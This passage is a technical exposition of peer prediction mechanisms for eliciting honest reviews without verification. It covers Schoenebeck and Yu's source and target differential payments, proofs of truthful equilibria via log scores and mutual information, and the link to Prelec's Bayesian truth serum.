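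P(B | a, c) ≠ P(B | a, c′)

where B is Bob's signal. Schoenebeck and Yu require this for every way of assigning the three roles. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), a proposal for paying the reviewers of scientific papers, makes the same assumption.

The paper example satisfies the condition. If Alice saw "good", her improved forecast is 0.765 after a "good" from Chloe and 0.5 after a "bad". It is enough that Chloe's signal changes the forecast for one of Alice's signals, and the three reviewers are interchangeable, so the condition holds for every assignment of roles.

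Now suppose that only Alice reads the paper. She likes it with probability 0.5 and tells Bob and Chloe in separate conversations, and each of them misunderstands her with probability 0.2. The prior is:

| | Both got Alice's verdict right | Only Bob did | Only Chloe did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice saw "good" | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Alice saw "bad" | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

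This prior has full support, and any two verdicts are related. Someone who knew only Chloe's verdict would give Bob's a 0.68 chance of matching it, as in the original example. But if Alice saw "good", she gives Bob a 0.8 chance of saying "good" whatever Chloe says. Chloe's report can't improve that forecast, so Chloe loses nothing by making it up.

The failure depends on Alice being the expert. If Bob were the expert and Alice the target, Chloe's report would help him, because he can't be sure that he understood Alice. Zhang and Chen can therefore assume less than Schoenebeck and Yu. They assign the agents' roles at random after collecting the reports, so Chloe's report need only matter to one of the people who might receive it. Under this prior, their method keeps honest reporting a strict equilibrium.

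The expert can also use relations that the 2005 method misses. In the earlier example, Alice and Chloe each toss a coin, and Bob's signal is whether the coins match. Suppose Bob misjudges this one time in ten. No single signal helps predict any other, so a forecast from one report alone is always 0.5. If Alice is the expert, her forecast of Bob's signal also starts at 0.5, but Chloe's report moves it to 0.9 or 0.1.

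Zhang and Chen prove that if two of an agent's signals lead her to the same beliefs about everyone else's signals, no payment scheme can make it strictly best for her to report them differently, even if the designer knows the prior. Whatever she reports, she expects the same payment after either signal, so a report that is best after one is also best after the other. Zhang and Chen leave open whether a designer who doesn't know the prior can handle all the remaining cases, including those that are not second-order stochastically relevant.

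### Why tastes may differ

None of these conditions requires the agents to agree, or even to judge by the same standard. Suppose that Bob tends to like papers that other people find bad, so he sees "good" with probability 0.2 if a paper is good by their standard and 0.8 if it is bad. If Alice saw "good", her initial forecast that he will say "good" is now 0.32, and a "good" from Chloe lowers it to 0.235. Chloe's report is exactly as useful as before. The method of Witkowski and Parkes would fail here, because a reviewer who liked the paper would lower her forecast of Bob's approval, and the designer would conclude that she disliked it.

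Alice needs to know whose report she is forecasting, so the editor names the target. Schoenebeck and Yu note that a description such as "a computer scientist" may be enough if it tells her enough about how the target's verdicts relate to the others'. Alice has also seen the paper, so if she likes it but knows that its topic is unpopular, she can allow for that, whereas a formula fitted to past ratings might not.

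### Doing everything in one round

The expert has to wait for the source's report, which is inconvenient in an online survey because people take part at different times. Zhang and Chen suggest asking each forecaster in advance what she would forecast after each report she might be shown. On a five-point scale, she gives 25 probabilities instead of five.

Schoenebeck and Yu ask for only one forecast. The editor draws a card at random from a deck with one card for each report the source could make, plus a blank. If Alice gets the blank, she gives her initial forecast and the editor pays her its log score. If the card shows "good", she forecasts Bob's report assuming that Chloe said "good". The editor pays her the log score if Chloe said "good", and nothing otherwise.

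Alice can't influence whether the card matches, and her forecast affects her pay only if it matches. So she should give the forecast that would be best if the supposition were true, which is her honest improved forecast. Full support is needed here too, because she has no reason to think carefully about a report she knows Chloe will never make.

With two verdicts, the blank comes up a third of the time and the card matches Chloe's report another third of the time, so Alice's expected score is a third of what it was in two rounds. With k possible reports, it shrinks by a factor of k + 1, and the editor can multiply the payments by k + 1 to compensate. This makes Alice's pay more variable. On a five-point scale, she would get a score only a third of the time, but it would be six times as large.

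Schoenebeck and Yu suggest simplifying the task further by asking Alice only for the probability p that Bob makes one randomly chosen report, since the log score depends only on the probability of what happened. The editor must then pay her ln p if Bob makes that report and ln(1 − p) if he doesn't, though Schoenebeck and Yu don't spell out the second payment. Without it, she would always announce p = 1.

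The card trick fails for signals on a continuous scale. If Chloe reports a real number, the chance that a randomly drawn number equals hers is zero, so Alice would never be scored on an improved forecast. Whole numbers still work, even with no upper limit, because the editor can draw from a distribution that gives every whole number a nonzero chance and pay more when an unlikely one matches.

### What remains for continuous signals

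The two-round version doesn't rely on a match, so it can handle continuous signals. The expert gives a probability density, and her score is the logarithm of the density at the target's report. Suppose a paper's quality and each reviewer's error follow standard normal distributions, and Alice's impression is x. Her initial forecast of Bob's impression is a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance 1.5. If Chloe reports y, the mean becomes (x + y)/3 and the variance falls to 1.33, which raises Alice's log score by 0.059 on average.

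Schoenebeck and Yu need a stronger relevance condition in this setting. Any two different signals of the source must lead to different forecasts for every signal of the expert, whereas previously the forecasts had to differ for only one of the expert's signals. On a continuous scale any single signal may have probability zero, so a difference that appears at only one of them might never affect a payment. The normal example meets the stronger condition because the mean of Alice's improved forecast depends on y for every x.

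Honesty is then still a strict equilibrium, but the guarantee about total payments is weaker. The mechanism is strongly truthful when there are finitely many signals, but when signals are continuous, honesty is only guaranteed to pay more than strategies that lose information. Reporting a reversible transformation of one's signal, such as its cube, may pay just as much.

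## Paying the source for improving the forecast

Schoenebeck and Yu call their mechanism Source Differential Peer Prediction. Bob and Chloe report their verdicts, a coin toss makes one of them the target and the other the source, and Alice forecasts the target's report before and after seeing the source's. The editor then scores her initial forecast Q and her improved forecast Q⁺ against the target's report t and pays all three:

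| Role | Payment |
|---|---|
| Expert | ln Q(t) + ln Q⁺(t) |
| Source | ln Q⁺(t) − 3 ln Q(t) |
| Target | 0 |

Suppose Bob is the target, all three saw "good", and everyone is honest. Alice's initial forecast scores −0.386 and her improved one scores −0.268, so she gets the sum, −0.654. Chloe gets the improved score minus three times the initial one, which is 0.889, and Bob gets nothing.

If Alice saw "good", the possible outcomes are:

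| Chloe reports | Bob reports | Probability | Alice gets | Chloe gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" | 0.52 | −0.654 | 0.889 | 0.235 |
| "good" | "bad" | 0.16 | −2.586 | 1.971 | −0.615 |
| "bad" | "good" | 0.16 | −1.079 | 0.464 | −0.615 |
| "bad" | "bad" | 0.16 | −1.833 | 2.725 | 0.893 |
| Average | | | −1.220 | 1.288 | 0.068 |

Chloe earns more in the second row, where her report misled Alice, than in the first, where it helped. This happens because most of her payment depends on how badly Alice's initial forecast did, which Chloe cannot influence. Alice would need a fee of at least 1.22 to break even on average.

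### Why the source is honest

Alice makes her initial forecast before she sees Chloe's report, so Chloe can affect only the ln Q⁺(t) term of her payment. Chloe therefore wants Alice's improved forecast to be as good as possible.

The cost of spoiling it has a name in information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution P to a distribution R is

D(P ‖ R) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / R(x) ]

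with the sum over all outcomes x. It is the expected log score that a forecaster who believes P gives up by announcing R. Since the log score is strictly proper, the divergence is zero if P and R are the same and positive otherwise.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob are honest and that Chloe saw c but reports c′. If Alice saw a, her improved forecast is P(· | a, c′), when it should have been P(· | a, c). Chloe's expected payment falls by

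Σ P(b | a, c) [ ln P(b | a, c) − ln P(b | a, c′) ] = D( P(· | a, c) ‖ P(· | a, c′) )

with the sum over Bob's possible reports b. Chloe doesn't know a, so her overall expected loss is the average of these divergences, weighted by P(a | c). None of them is negative. Second-order stochastic relevance guarantees that the two forecasts differ for at least one of Alice's signals, and full support guarantees that Chloe considers that signal possible. Every lie therefore has a positive expected cost. So does choosing between lies at random, since the cost is then an average of the costs of the separate lies.

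In the paper example, suppose Chloe saw "good" but reports "bad". With probability 0.68, Alice also saw "good". She then gives Bob a 0.5 chance of saying "good" instead of the correct 0.765, which lowers Chloe's expected payment by 0.148. With probability 0.32, Alice saw "bad". She then gives Bob a 0.235 chance of saying "good" instead of the correct 0.5, which lowers Chloe's expected payment by 0.164. On average, lying lowers Chloe's payment by 0.153.

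### Why the target is honest

The target gets zero whatever he reports. If Bob knew in advance that he was the target, he could pick a verdict at random without losing anything, and Alice would have nothing to forecast.

The coin toss prevents this because it comes after both reports are in. When Bob writes his report, he may still turn out to be the source, and only then does the report affect his pay. He therefore does best to report as he would if he were certain to be the source. The uncertainty halves his expected loss from lying, from 0.153 to 0.076, but lying still lowers his expected pay, so honesty remains a strict equilibrium. For this argument to work, Bob's signal must be relevant to a forecast of Chloe's, and hers to a forecast of his, which is one reason Schoenebeck and Yu require relevance for every assignment of roles.

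The incentive to read the paper is weaker than in the 2005 method. If Chloe guesses while the others read and report honestly, her guess is wrong half the time. This lowers her average score as the source by 0.076, or by 0.038 after accounting for the coin toss. In the 2005 method, guessing lowered a reviewer's average score by 0.136. If reading takes $10 worth of a reviewer's time, the editor must multiply the scores by 262, compared with 74 in the 2005 method.

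### Why three times the initial score

In slides on the mechanism, Schoenebeck and Yu first pay the source only the improved score. This makes honesty a strict equilibrium, but, as in Zhang and Chen's method, the three can earn more in total if Bob and Chloe always say "good".

Since the source can't affect the initial score, the editor can subtract any multiple of it from her payment without changing her incentives. He can therefore choose the multiple that gives the right total. Alice's payment contains each score once and the source's contains the improved score once, so subtracting three initial scores leaves

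2 [ ln Q⁺(t) − ln Q(t) ]

which is twice the improvement in the forecast. When everyone is honest, the expected improvement is the conditional mutual information I(B;C | A), where A, B and C are the signals of Alice, Bob and Chloe. In the paper example it is 0.034, so the expected total is 0.068.

Other multiples would give the following expected totals:

| Initial scores subtracted | Everyone is honest | Bob and Chloe always say "good" | Bob and Chloe toss coins |
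|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.812 | 0 | −2.079 |
| 1 | −1.186 | 0 | −1.386 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.322 | 0 | 1.386 |

In the last two columns Alice knows what the others are doing and forecasts accordingly. With a multiple below three, the total rewards reports that are easy to predict, and with a multiple above three it rewards reports that are hard to predict. At five, random verdicts earn more than honest ones. Only at three does the total depend on nothing but the improvement. (Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which adapts the mechanism to language models, subtract the initial score only once.)

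The expert's forecasts make such a total possible with a single question. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study payments to two agents who answer many similar questions and never make forecasts. They note that no payment based on a fixed number of answers has an average exactly equal to the mutual information. They also look for other measures that are zero for unrelated reports and never rise when either agent garbles hers. They prove that with two possible answers and at most three questions, the only such measure the designer can estimate without bias is always zero. Alice avoids this problem by stating probabilities that the editor would otherwise have to estimate from many answers.

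### Why no other equilibrium pays more in total

Let B′ and C′ be Bob's and Chloe's reports in any equilibrium, honest or not. These reports may depend on the signals B and C in any way, including at random. Alice is paid by two log scores, so in equilibrium both her forecasts must be correct given Bob's and Chloe's strategies. If they always say "good", for example, she forecasts "good" with certainty. Her initial forecast is the true distribution of B′ given A, and her improved forecast is the true distribution of B′ given A and C′. The expected total is twice the average gain in log score from the initial forecast to the improved one, or 2 I(B′;C′ | A).

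The data-processing inequality now applies twice, once for each reporter:

I(B′;C′ | A) ≤ I(B;C′ | A) ≤ I(B;C | A)

When everyone is honest, the agents get the right-hand side, apart from the factor of two. Mutual information is symmetric, so the result is the same whichever way the coin falls.

This shows that no equilibrium has a higher total than honesty. To be strongly truthful, the mechanism must also rule out ties, except with relabellings. Suppose Chloe sometimes makes the same report after two different signals. When Alice sees that report, she can't tell which signal Chloe had, even though the two signals call for different forecasts of Bob's signal for at least one of Alice's own signals. This loses information, so the second inequality is strict. A tie therefore requires Chloe to never use one report for two signals. Since there are only as many reports as signals, she must use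 exactly one report for each signal, so she has at most renamed them. The same reasoning applies to Bob.

The argument depends on Alice's forecasts being correct, so it covers only equilibria. Schoenebeck and Yu state the theorem for all sets of strategies, but their proof doesn't establish that, and the wider claim is false. Suppose Bob and Chloe are honest and Alice deliberately spoils her initial forecast by giving the verdict she saw a probability of 0.01. The expected total rises from 0.068 to 5.08. This isn't an equilibrium, because Alice loses 2.51 by doing so. But Chloe gains 7.52, so the two of them would profit from a private deal, which is why the assumption that there are no side contracts is essential.

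The result about equilibria is stronger than earlier ones. Schoenebeck and Yu list two earlier detail-free mechanisms for a single question that are strongly truthful, both of which require the agents to be interchangeable. Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, needs an unlimited number of agents. The other, from Kong and Schoenebeck's *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), rewards each agent for agreeing with others and the whole group for disagreement. It needs six agents, by Schoenebeck and Yu's count, and its truthful equilibrium beats only those equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. Zhang and Chen's method works for three agents who differ, but it lacks the guarantee about totals.

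### Swapped labels

Suppose Bob and Chloe both report "good" when they saw "bad" and "bad" when they saw "good", and Alice knows it. She reads Chloe's "good" as "bad" and swaps the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in her forecasts of Bob's report. Every score is then the same as if Bob and Chloe had been honest. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no detail-free mechanism can avoid this.

Their argument compares two journals, one where nine papers in ten are good and one where nine in ten are bad. If reviewers at the first journal swap their verdicts, their reports and forecasts are distributed exactly like those of honest reviewers at the second. An editor who doesn't know which journal he is working for must therefore pay both groups the same on average. Likewise, honest reviewers at the first journal must earn the same on average as reviewers who swap their verdicts at the second.

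Now suppose he had found payments under which honesty always earned more than swapping. Swapping reviewers at each journal earn the same as honest reviewers at the other. Honest reviewers at the first journal would therefore earn more than honest reviewers at the second, and honest reviewers at the second would earn more than honest reviewers at the first, which is impossible.

With more than two labels the chain is longer, but it still returns to its starting point, because repeating the same relabelling enough times restores the original labels. The comparison also shows that if honesty is an equilibrium under every prior, swapping is too, because each swapping reviewer faces the same choices, with the same payments, as an honest reviewer at the other journal.

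The reviewers needn't all use the same relabelling. Chloe alone could swap her verdicts, provided that Alice knows about it. When agents may judge by different standards, the editor can't tell whether Chloe is swapping her verdicts or honestly likes what the others dislike. Kong and Schoenebeck show that if he knows the agents are interchangeable, the impossibility covers only relabellings that all of them share.

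Kong and Schoenebeck consider such equilibria unnatural and risky. They take as much work as honesty, since the reviewers still have to read the paper, and they pay no more. They also require coordination, because Chloe loses money if she swaps while the others expect honesty. An honest misunderstanding seems a more likely cause than a plot. If a whole panel takes 1 to be the top mark on a five-point scale when the editor meant 5, the editor can't detect the mistake from the payments.

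### Who gains from honesty

Strong truthfulness is about the agents' total payoff, so an individual agent may still prefer another equilibrium. If Bob and Chloe always say "good" and Alice forecasts it with certainty, all three get zero. If everyone is honest, Alice expects −1.220, while Bob and Chloe, who are each the source half the time, expect 0.644. Alice would therefore prefer that they always say "good". Paying her a fee doesn't change this preference, because she would get the fee either way.

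Alice can't bring this about alone, since she reports only forecasts. The equilibrium is also less stable than its counterpart in the 2005 method, where a reviewer who was the only one to say "bad" lost money. Here Bob and Chloe get zero whatever they report, so either of them can switch to honesty without losing money. But the switch could give Alice an infinite loss, and the source's payment would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. In practice the editor would have to forbid forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

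The guarantee also leaves out the cost of effort. With the multiplier of 262, honest reviewers together average $17.85 more than they would if Bob and Chloe always said "good". But reading the paper costs the three of them a total of $30. They would be better off agreeing not to read it, even though each has a reason to read if the others do. The editor can fix this by raising the multiplier above 440.

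Schoenebeck and Yu suggest having each of the three agents play every role. This gives the editor a third verdict, because Alice never reports hers in the basic version, and it spreads the gains and losses among the reviewers. If each reviewer is once the expert, once the target and once the source, she expects −1.220 + 0 + 1.288 = 0.068 from honesty, compared with zero if everyone always says "good".

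The repair works if the prior is symmetric, meaning it treats the agents as interchangeable. When they also use the same strategy, each expects an equal share of the total, so whatever maximises the total also maximises each share. Schoenebeck and Yu conclude that every agent's expected payment under honesty is then non-negative and at least as high as in any other equilibrium where all use the same strategy.

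It can fail if the agents differ. Suppose half of all papers are good, Alice and Bob judge a paper correctly nine times in ten, and Chloe does so only six times in ten. If everyone is honest and takes each role once, the total is 0.435, but Chloe's expected share is −0.203. She forecasts badly because she knows less. When she is the source, Alice and Bob can forecast each other fairly well without her, so the initial score is close to zero and subtracting it adds little to her payment. Chloe would prefer everyone to always say "good", although the other two together would lose more than she would gain.

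### Other scoring rules

Honesty remains a strict equilibrium if the editor replaces the log score with any other strictly proper rule, because the source still wants Alice's improved forecast to be as good as possible and Alice still does best to state her true beliefs. The source's loss from a lie is a Kullback-Leibler divergence under the log score, while under the Brier score it is the expected squared distance between the right forecast and the one Alice makes.

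The guarantee about the total may not hold under other scoring rules, because it relied on the data-processing inequality for both reporters, and those rules guarantee the inequality only for the source. Aznag and colleagues draw the same distinction. A measure that one agent can't raise by garbling is enough to keep that agent honest, but to pay two agents by the same measure, the designer needs one that neither can raise by garbling.

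With a finer scale, reviewers can earn more by discarding a little information. Suppose the reviewers in the paper example award stars. Those who like a paper give it four or five, and those who dislike it give it one or two, with the choice within each pair depending almost entirely on mood. (If it depended entirely on mood, the prior would not be second-order stochastically relevant.) Under the Brier score, the reviewers' expected total pay is about 0.030 if everyone is honest. Now suppose that Bob and Chloe use only two and four stars, and that Alice would treat an unexpected one as a two and an unexpected five as a four. This is also an equilibrium, and the expected total is about 0.061, roughly twice as much.

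This happens because the Brier score squares the changes in Alice's forecast. A favourable rating from Bob can be either four or five stars. If Chloe's report raises the chance of a favourable rating by ten percentage points, split evenly between the two, each becomes five points more likely. The squares of two five-point changes add up to half the square of one ten-point change. The log score depends on ratios of probabilities, which don't change when a rating is split in two. Its total is therefore about 0.068 on either scale, and slightly higher on the finer one if the choice of star carries any information.

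This problem can't arise with only two possible verdicts. If Bob garbles his verdict, every change in Alice's forecast of his report shrinks by the same factor, so the squared changes shrink too. With the Brier score, the mechanism therefore remains strongly truthful for yes-or-no questions, and no payment can be infinite. In the paper example, the expected total is 0.061 under honest reporting and zero when Bob and Chloe always say "good".

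## Paying the target, and the link to Bayesian truth serum

In Source Differential Peer Prediction, Chloe earns more when her report improves Alice's forecast, and Bob, whose report Alice forecasts, gets nothing. Schoenebeck and Yu also propose Target Differential Peer Prediction, which gives the reward for the improvement to Bob. Only the payments change (Q and Q⁺ are again Alice's initial and improved forecasts, and t is the target's report):

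| Role | Payment |
|---|---|
| Expert | ln Q(t) + ln Q⁺(t) |
| Source | −2 ln Q(t) |
| Target | ln Q⁺(t) − ln Q(t) |

Suppose again that Bob is the target, all three saw "good", and everyone is honest. Alice's forecast rises from 0.68 to 0.765, so Bob gets −0.268 + 0.386 = 0.117. Chloe gets 0.771, which is twice 0.386, and Alice gets −0.654 as before. If Alice saw "good", the possible outcomes are:

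| Chloe reports | Bob reports | Probability | Alice gets | Chloe gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" | 0.52 | −0.654 | 0.771 | 0.117 |
| "good" | "bad" | 0.16 | −2.586 | 2.279 | −0.307 |
| "bad" | "good" | 0.16 | −1.079 | 0.771 | −0.307 |
| "bad" | "bad" | 0.16 | −1.833 | 2.279 | 0.446 |
| Average | | | −1.220 | 1.254 | 0.034 |

In each row, the three payments add up to the same total as under source payment, because the editor has only moved the term ln Q⁺(t) − ln Q(t) from Chloe to Bob. So the earlier argument that no other equilibrium pays more in total still applies, and Alice has the same reasons to forecast honestly.

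The remaining −2 ln Q(t) has to go to Chloe. If Alice received it, she would spoil her initial forecast to increase it, and if Bob received it, he would report whatever Alice least expected. Chloe can't influence it, so if she knew that she was the source, she could report anything. She is honest because the coin might make her the target.

### Being paid to match a forecast

Bob's honesty is surprising. A proper scoring rule keeps a forecaster honest on the assumption that she can't change the outcome. Bob can't change the forecasts, but his report is the outcome. In a prediction market of the kind Robin Hanson designed, each forecaster earns her own score minus the previous forecaster's, once the outcome is known. Target payment pays that same difference to Bob, who decides the outcome, which seems to give him a reason to cheat.

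If the editor paid Bob only the score of the improved forecast, Bob could expect to score higher by misreporting. Suppose nine papers in ten are good and Bob saw "bad". He would expect a score of −1.275 for reporting "bad" and −0.397 for reporting "good", because Alice usually expects "good".

Subtracting the initial score removes this advantage. On average, Alice's initial forecast would score −1.310 against a "bad" from Bob and −0.337 against a "good". After the subtraction, Bob expects 0.034 if he is honest and −0.061 if he lies. He earns a positive score only if Chloe's report makes his answer more likely, however likely it was to begin with. Because he saw "bad", he thinks Chloe is more likely to have seen "bad" than Alice's forecasts imply, and a "bad" from Chloe would raise the probability Alice gives to a "bad" from him.

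### The target as a forecaster of the source

The proof shows that this reasoning works for any number of signals. Suppose that Alice and Chloe are honest, that their signals are a and c, and that Bob saw b but reports b′. His payment is

ln P(b′ | a, c) − ln P(b′ | a) = ln [ P(b′ | a, c) / P(b′ | a) ]

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P(c | a) gives

ln [ P(b′, c | a) / ( P(b′ | a) P(c | a) ) ]

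In this form Bob's report and Chloe's play the same part, since exchanging them leaves the fraction unchanged. Dividing the joint probability by P(b′ | a) turns it into a forecast of Chloe's report:

ln [ P(c | a, b′) / P(c | a) ] = ln P(c | a, b′) − ln P(c | a)

The first term is the log score of someone who forecasts Chloe's report after learning Alice's signal and Bob's report. The second term doesn't depend on Bob's report. So although the editor compares Bob's report with forecasts of it, he pays Bob as if the report had been used to forecast Chloe's.

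The table above has an example. When Chloe says "good" and Bob says "bad", Alice's probability for Bob's "bad" falls from 0.32 to 0.235, a factor of 0.735. If she had been forecasting Chloe and had then seen Bob's "bad", her probability for Chloe's "good" would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.5, the same factor.

The rest follows from the properness of the log score. For each signal a that Alice may have, the right forecast of Chloe is P(· | a, b), and a lie replaces it with P(· | a, b′). Bob's expected loss is the average of the divergences

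D( P(· | a, b) ‖ P(· | a, b′) )

weighted by P(a | b). As with the source, second-order stochastic relevance and full support make this average positive, so honesty is his only best reply. Bob needn't know Alice's signal or make any forecast himself.

This loss has the same form as Chloe's loss when she lies as the source, but with the two of them swapped. In the paper example both losses equal 0.153, so the editor needs the same multiplier to make reading the paper worthwhile.

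### Why the score must be logarithmic

The middle step of the proof turned a difference of scores into the logarithm of a symmetric fraction. Other proper scoring rules don't allow this, and Schoenebeck and Yu give an example in which the Brier score rewards a lie. Alice always sees the same thing, so she knows only the prior. Bob and Chloe each see 1, 2 or 3, with these probabilities:

| | Chloe sees 1 | Chloe sees 2 | Chloe sees 3 |
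|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Bob sees 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Bob sees 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

If the editor pays Bob the improvement in the Brier score, Bob averages 0.0878 when he is always honest and 0.0990 when he reports a 2 whenever he sees a 1.

Suppose Bob saw 1. Alice initially gives "1" a probability of 0.39 and "2" a probability of 0.27. From his signal, Bob knows how likely each of Chloe's reports is, so he can work out that Alice's improved forecast will average 0.398 for "1" and 0.292 for "2". Under the Brier score, his reward is proportional to how many percentage points his reported answer gains (the sum of squares in the formula is the same whatever he reports). "2" gains more, so he does better by falsely reporting "2".

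The log score rewards proportional changes instead. If Chloe reports 1 or 2, Alice's probability for "2" drops to about half of what it was, and if Chloe reports 3, it nearly doubles. Her probability for "1" changes by a much smaller factor. Halving lowers Bob's score by as much as doubling raises it, and Bob thinks halving is more likely, so he expects a log score of −0.134 for reporting 2 and 0.010 for reporting 1.

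The Brier score can't fail this way when there are only two possible verdicts. If Bob saw "good", he expects Chloe's report to raise Alice's probability for "good" on average, and the probability for "bad" has to fall by the same amount.

Schoenebeck and Yu explain why the log score is special by generalising mutual information in two ways. The first replaces the log score with another proper scoring rule, which keeps the link to forecasts but usually loses the symmetry between the two agents. The second compares the signals' joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent, using a convex function other than the one behind the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This keeps the symmetry but loses the link to forecasts. Only ordinary mutual information belongs to both families. Source payment needs only the link to forecasts to keep people honest, but target payment also needs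 the symmetry.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec used a version of this reversal much earlier, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), which introduced the first detail-free mechanism for a single question. Each respondent gives an answer and a forecast of how everyone's answers will be distributed. As Lehmann puts it, the designer learns about the common prior from the respondents instead of having to know it already.

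The scoring favours answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which most Americans get wrong. In one survey 67% said yes and 33% said no, but the respondents had predicted 77% and 23%. "No" was therefore the surprisingly common answer, and it is correct. Respondents who knew this expected to be in the minority, but the rest underestimated how many would disagree with them. When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes against a predicted 59%, so the surprisingly common answer was "yes", which is also correct.

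A respondent's score has two parts. If she gives answer k, her information score is

ln ( x̄ₖ / ȳₖ )

where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. (To get a geometric mean, average the logarithms and convert back.) Her prediction score is

Σ x̄ₖ ln ( yₖ / x̄ₖ )

where yₖ is her own forecast and the sum runs over all answers. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

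Suppose a huge crowd reviews a paper from the field in which nine papers in ten are good, and everyone is honest. Reviewers who saw "good" predict that 78% will say "good", and those who saw "bad" predict 62%. The information scores are:

| Paper | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "good" | 80% | 75% | 0.069 |
| Good | "bad" | 20% | 24% | −0.193 |
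| Bad | "good" | 20% | 65% | −1.172 |
| Bad | "bad" | 80% | 34% | 0.848 |

A reviewer who saw "bad" still thinks the paper is good with probability 0.69, and that most people will say so. But she expects an information score of 0.127 for "bad" and −0.313 for "good". She treats her own opinion as a small sample of the crowd's, so she expects more "bad" verdicts than the other reviewers do on average. She therefore expects the share of "bad" verdicts to exceed the predicted share.

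Prelec proves that in an infinite crowd honesty is the only strict equilibrium, apart from relabellings. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) points out that if the editor weights the two parts equally, all the scores add up to zero whatever people report, so no equilibrium can give the crowd a higher total score than another. Schoenebeck and Yu therefore give the information score more weight. If it counts double, honest reviewers in the example average 0.059, compared with zero when everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will.

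Few respondents could work any of this out for themselves. Prelec describes a 2012 survey in which he, Leslie John and George Loewenstein asked researchers about their own questionable practices. They told participants that truthful answers would increase a donation made on their behalf, that they didn't need to understand the formula, and that they could read the paper in *Science* if they wanted. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method. It means people don't have to follow how their answers determine their pay, but their honesty then depends at least partly on trust in the surveyor, so a false assurance might work just as well.

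### The crowd as the source

The information score turns out to be a target payment. Take Bob as the person to be scored and Alice as any other member of the crowd, and let all the remaining members together play Chloe. Alice's forecast of the crowd's answers doubles as an initial forecast of Bob's, because she has no reason to think that Bob differs from the rest. The share of the crowd that gave Bob's answer serves as the improved forecast. His information score, measured against Alice's forecast, is then

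ln (share who gave Bob's answer) − ln (Alice's forecast of that answer)

which has the form ln Q⁺(t) − ln Q(t). Using a geometric mean of predictions, as Prelec does, amounts to averaging this over everyone who could be Alice.

In Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, Alice has to make a second forecast after seeing Chloe's report. Here nobody has to, because the editor gets the improved forecast from the crowd's answers.

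The reversal lemma implies that Bob's payment is equivalent to a score for using his answer to forecast everyone else's. In a huge crowd, the other answers reveal whether the paper is good, so he is in effect forecasting that. Prelec proved much the same result. With equal weights, an honest respondent's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. For example, a reviewer who saw "good" gives a probability of 0.973 that the paper is good, and one who saw "bad" gives 0.692. If the paper is good, the first outscores the second by ln(0.973/0.692) = 0.340. Prelec therefore also uses the scores to identify who is likely to be right.

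Kong and Schoenebeck had already used information theory to show that the honest equilibrium of Bayesian truth serum pays more in total than any other equilibrium except relabellings of it. The target view adds a simple reason why an individual respondent is honest. Schoenebeck and Yu describe Prelec's original proof as short but "opaque".

All this depends on the crowd's share being the forecast a Bayesian would make after seeing the other answers. Schoenebeck and Yu show that the share and the forecast converge as the crowd grows, since both approach the true frequency, which here is 80% or 20%. In a small crowd, the two can differ widely. With three reviewers, the share that excludes Alice and Bob is just Chloe's answer, so it is 0 or 1, and Bob scores minus infinity whenever she disagrees with him.

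Counting everyone's answer, including the respondent's own, avoids the infinite scores but gives her a new reason to lie. Her own answer raises the share of whatever she reports, which helps make that answer look surprisingly common, and the effect is largest for a rare answer. Suppose the editor uses Prelec's formula with equal weights and half of all papers are good. With three reviewers, one who saw "good" expects a score of zero if she is honest and 0.015 if she says "bad". A fourth reviewer is enough to make honesty an equilibrium. But when nine papers in ten are good, even ten reviewers are too few, because one who saw "good" gains 0.032 by saying "bad". The number of reviewers needed therefore depends on the prior, which the designer isn't supposed to know.

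The respondents must also be alike, because Prelec's model assumes that everyone's signal is drawn from the same distribution and that the signals are independent given the true state. Suppose half of all papers are good but Bob's taste is the reverse of everyone else's. If he dislikes a paper, he thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it is one the crowd likes. He expects an information score of −0.434 for admitting his dislike and 0.126 for claiming to like it. In the three-person mechanism, Alice can allow for Bob's taste because she knows she is forecasting him, but the crowd's average can't be adjusted in this way.

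Several later designs work with small groups. Prelec lists a 2012 robust version of Bayesian truth serum by Witkowski and Parkes, which handles two possible answers, and a 2013 extension by Radanovic and Faltings to more than two. According to Schoenebeck and Yu, honesty is still an equilibrium in these designs, but it is no longer guaranteed to pay the most. Their poster on the mechanisms groups the robust version and Zhang and Chen's method with those that pay the source, so the robust version no longer pays the target as the original does.

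### Prelec's versions for two people

The idea of paying the target is older than Bayesian truth serum. Schoenebeck and Yu trace it to Prelec's unpublished 2001 working paper, *A Two-Person Scoring Rule for Subjective Reports*, which studies "information pump" games. These games also use the improvement in a log score to encourage honest reports. In the literature that Schoenebeck and Yu review, only a footnote in Miller and colleagues' article mentions the working paper.

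The 2001 paper contains a special case of the reversal lemma, which assumes that any two of Bob's signals lead to different probabilities for every one of Chloe's signals, whatever Alice saw. Schoenebeck and Yu need the probabilities to differ for only one combination of Alice's and Chloe's signals. This weaker condition is useful on a long rating scale, where two neighbouring ratings may well imply the same probability of some third rating. Schoenebeck and Yu also add the result about total payments, which they derive from the connection with mutual information.

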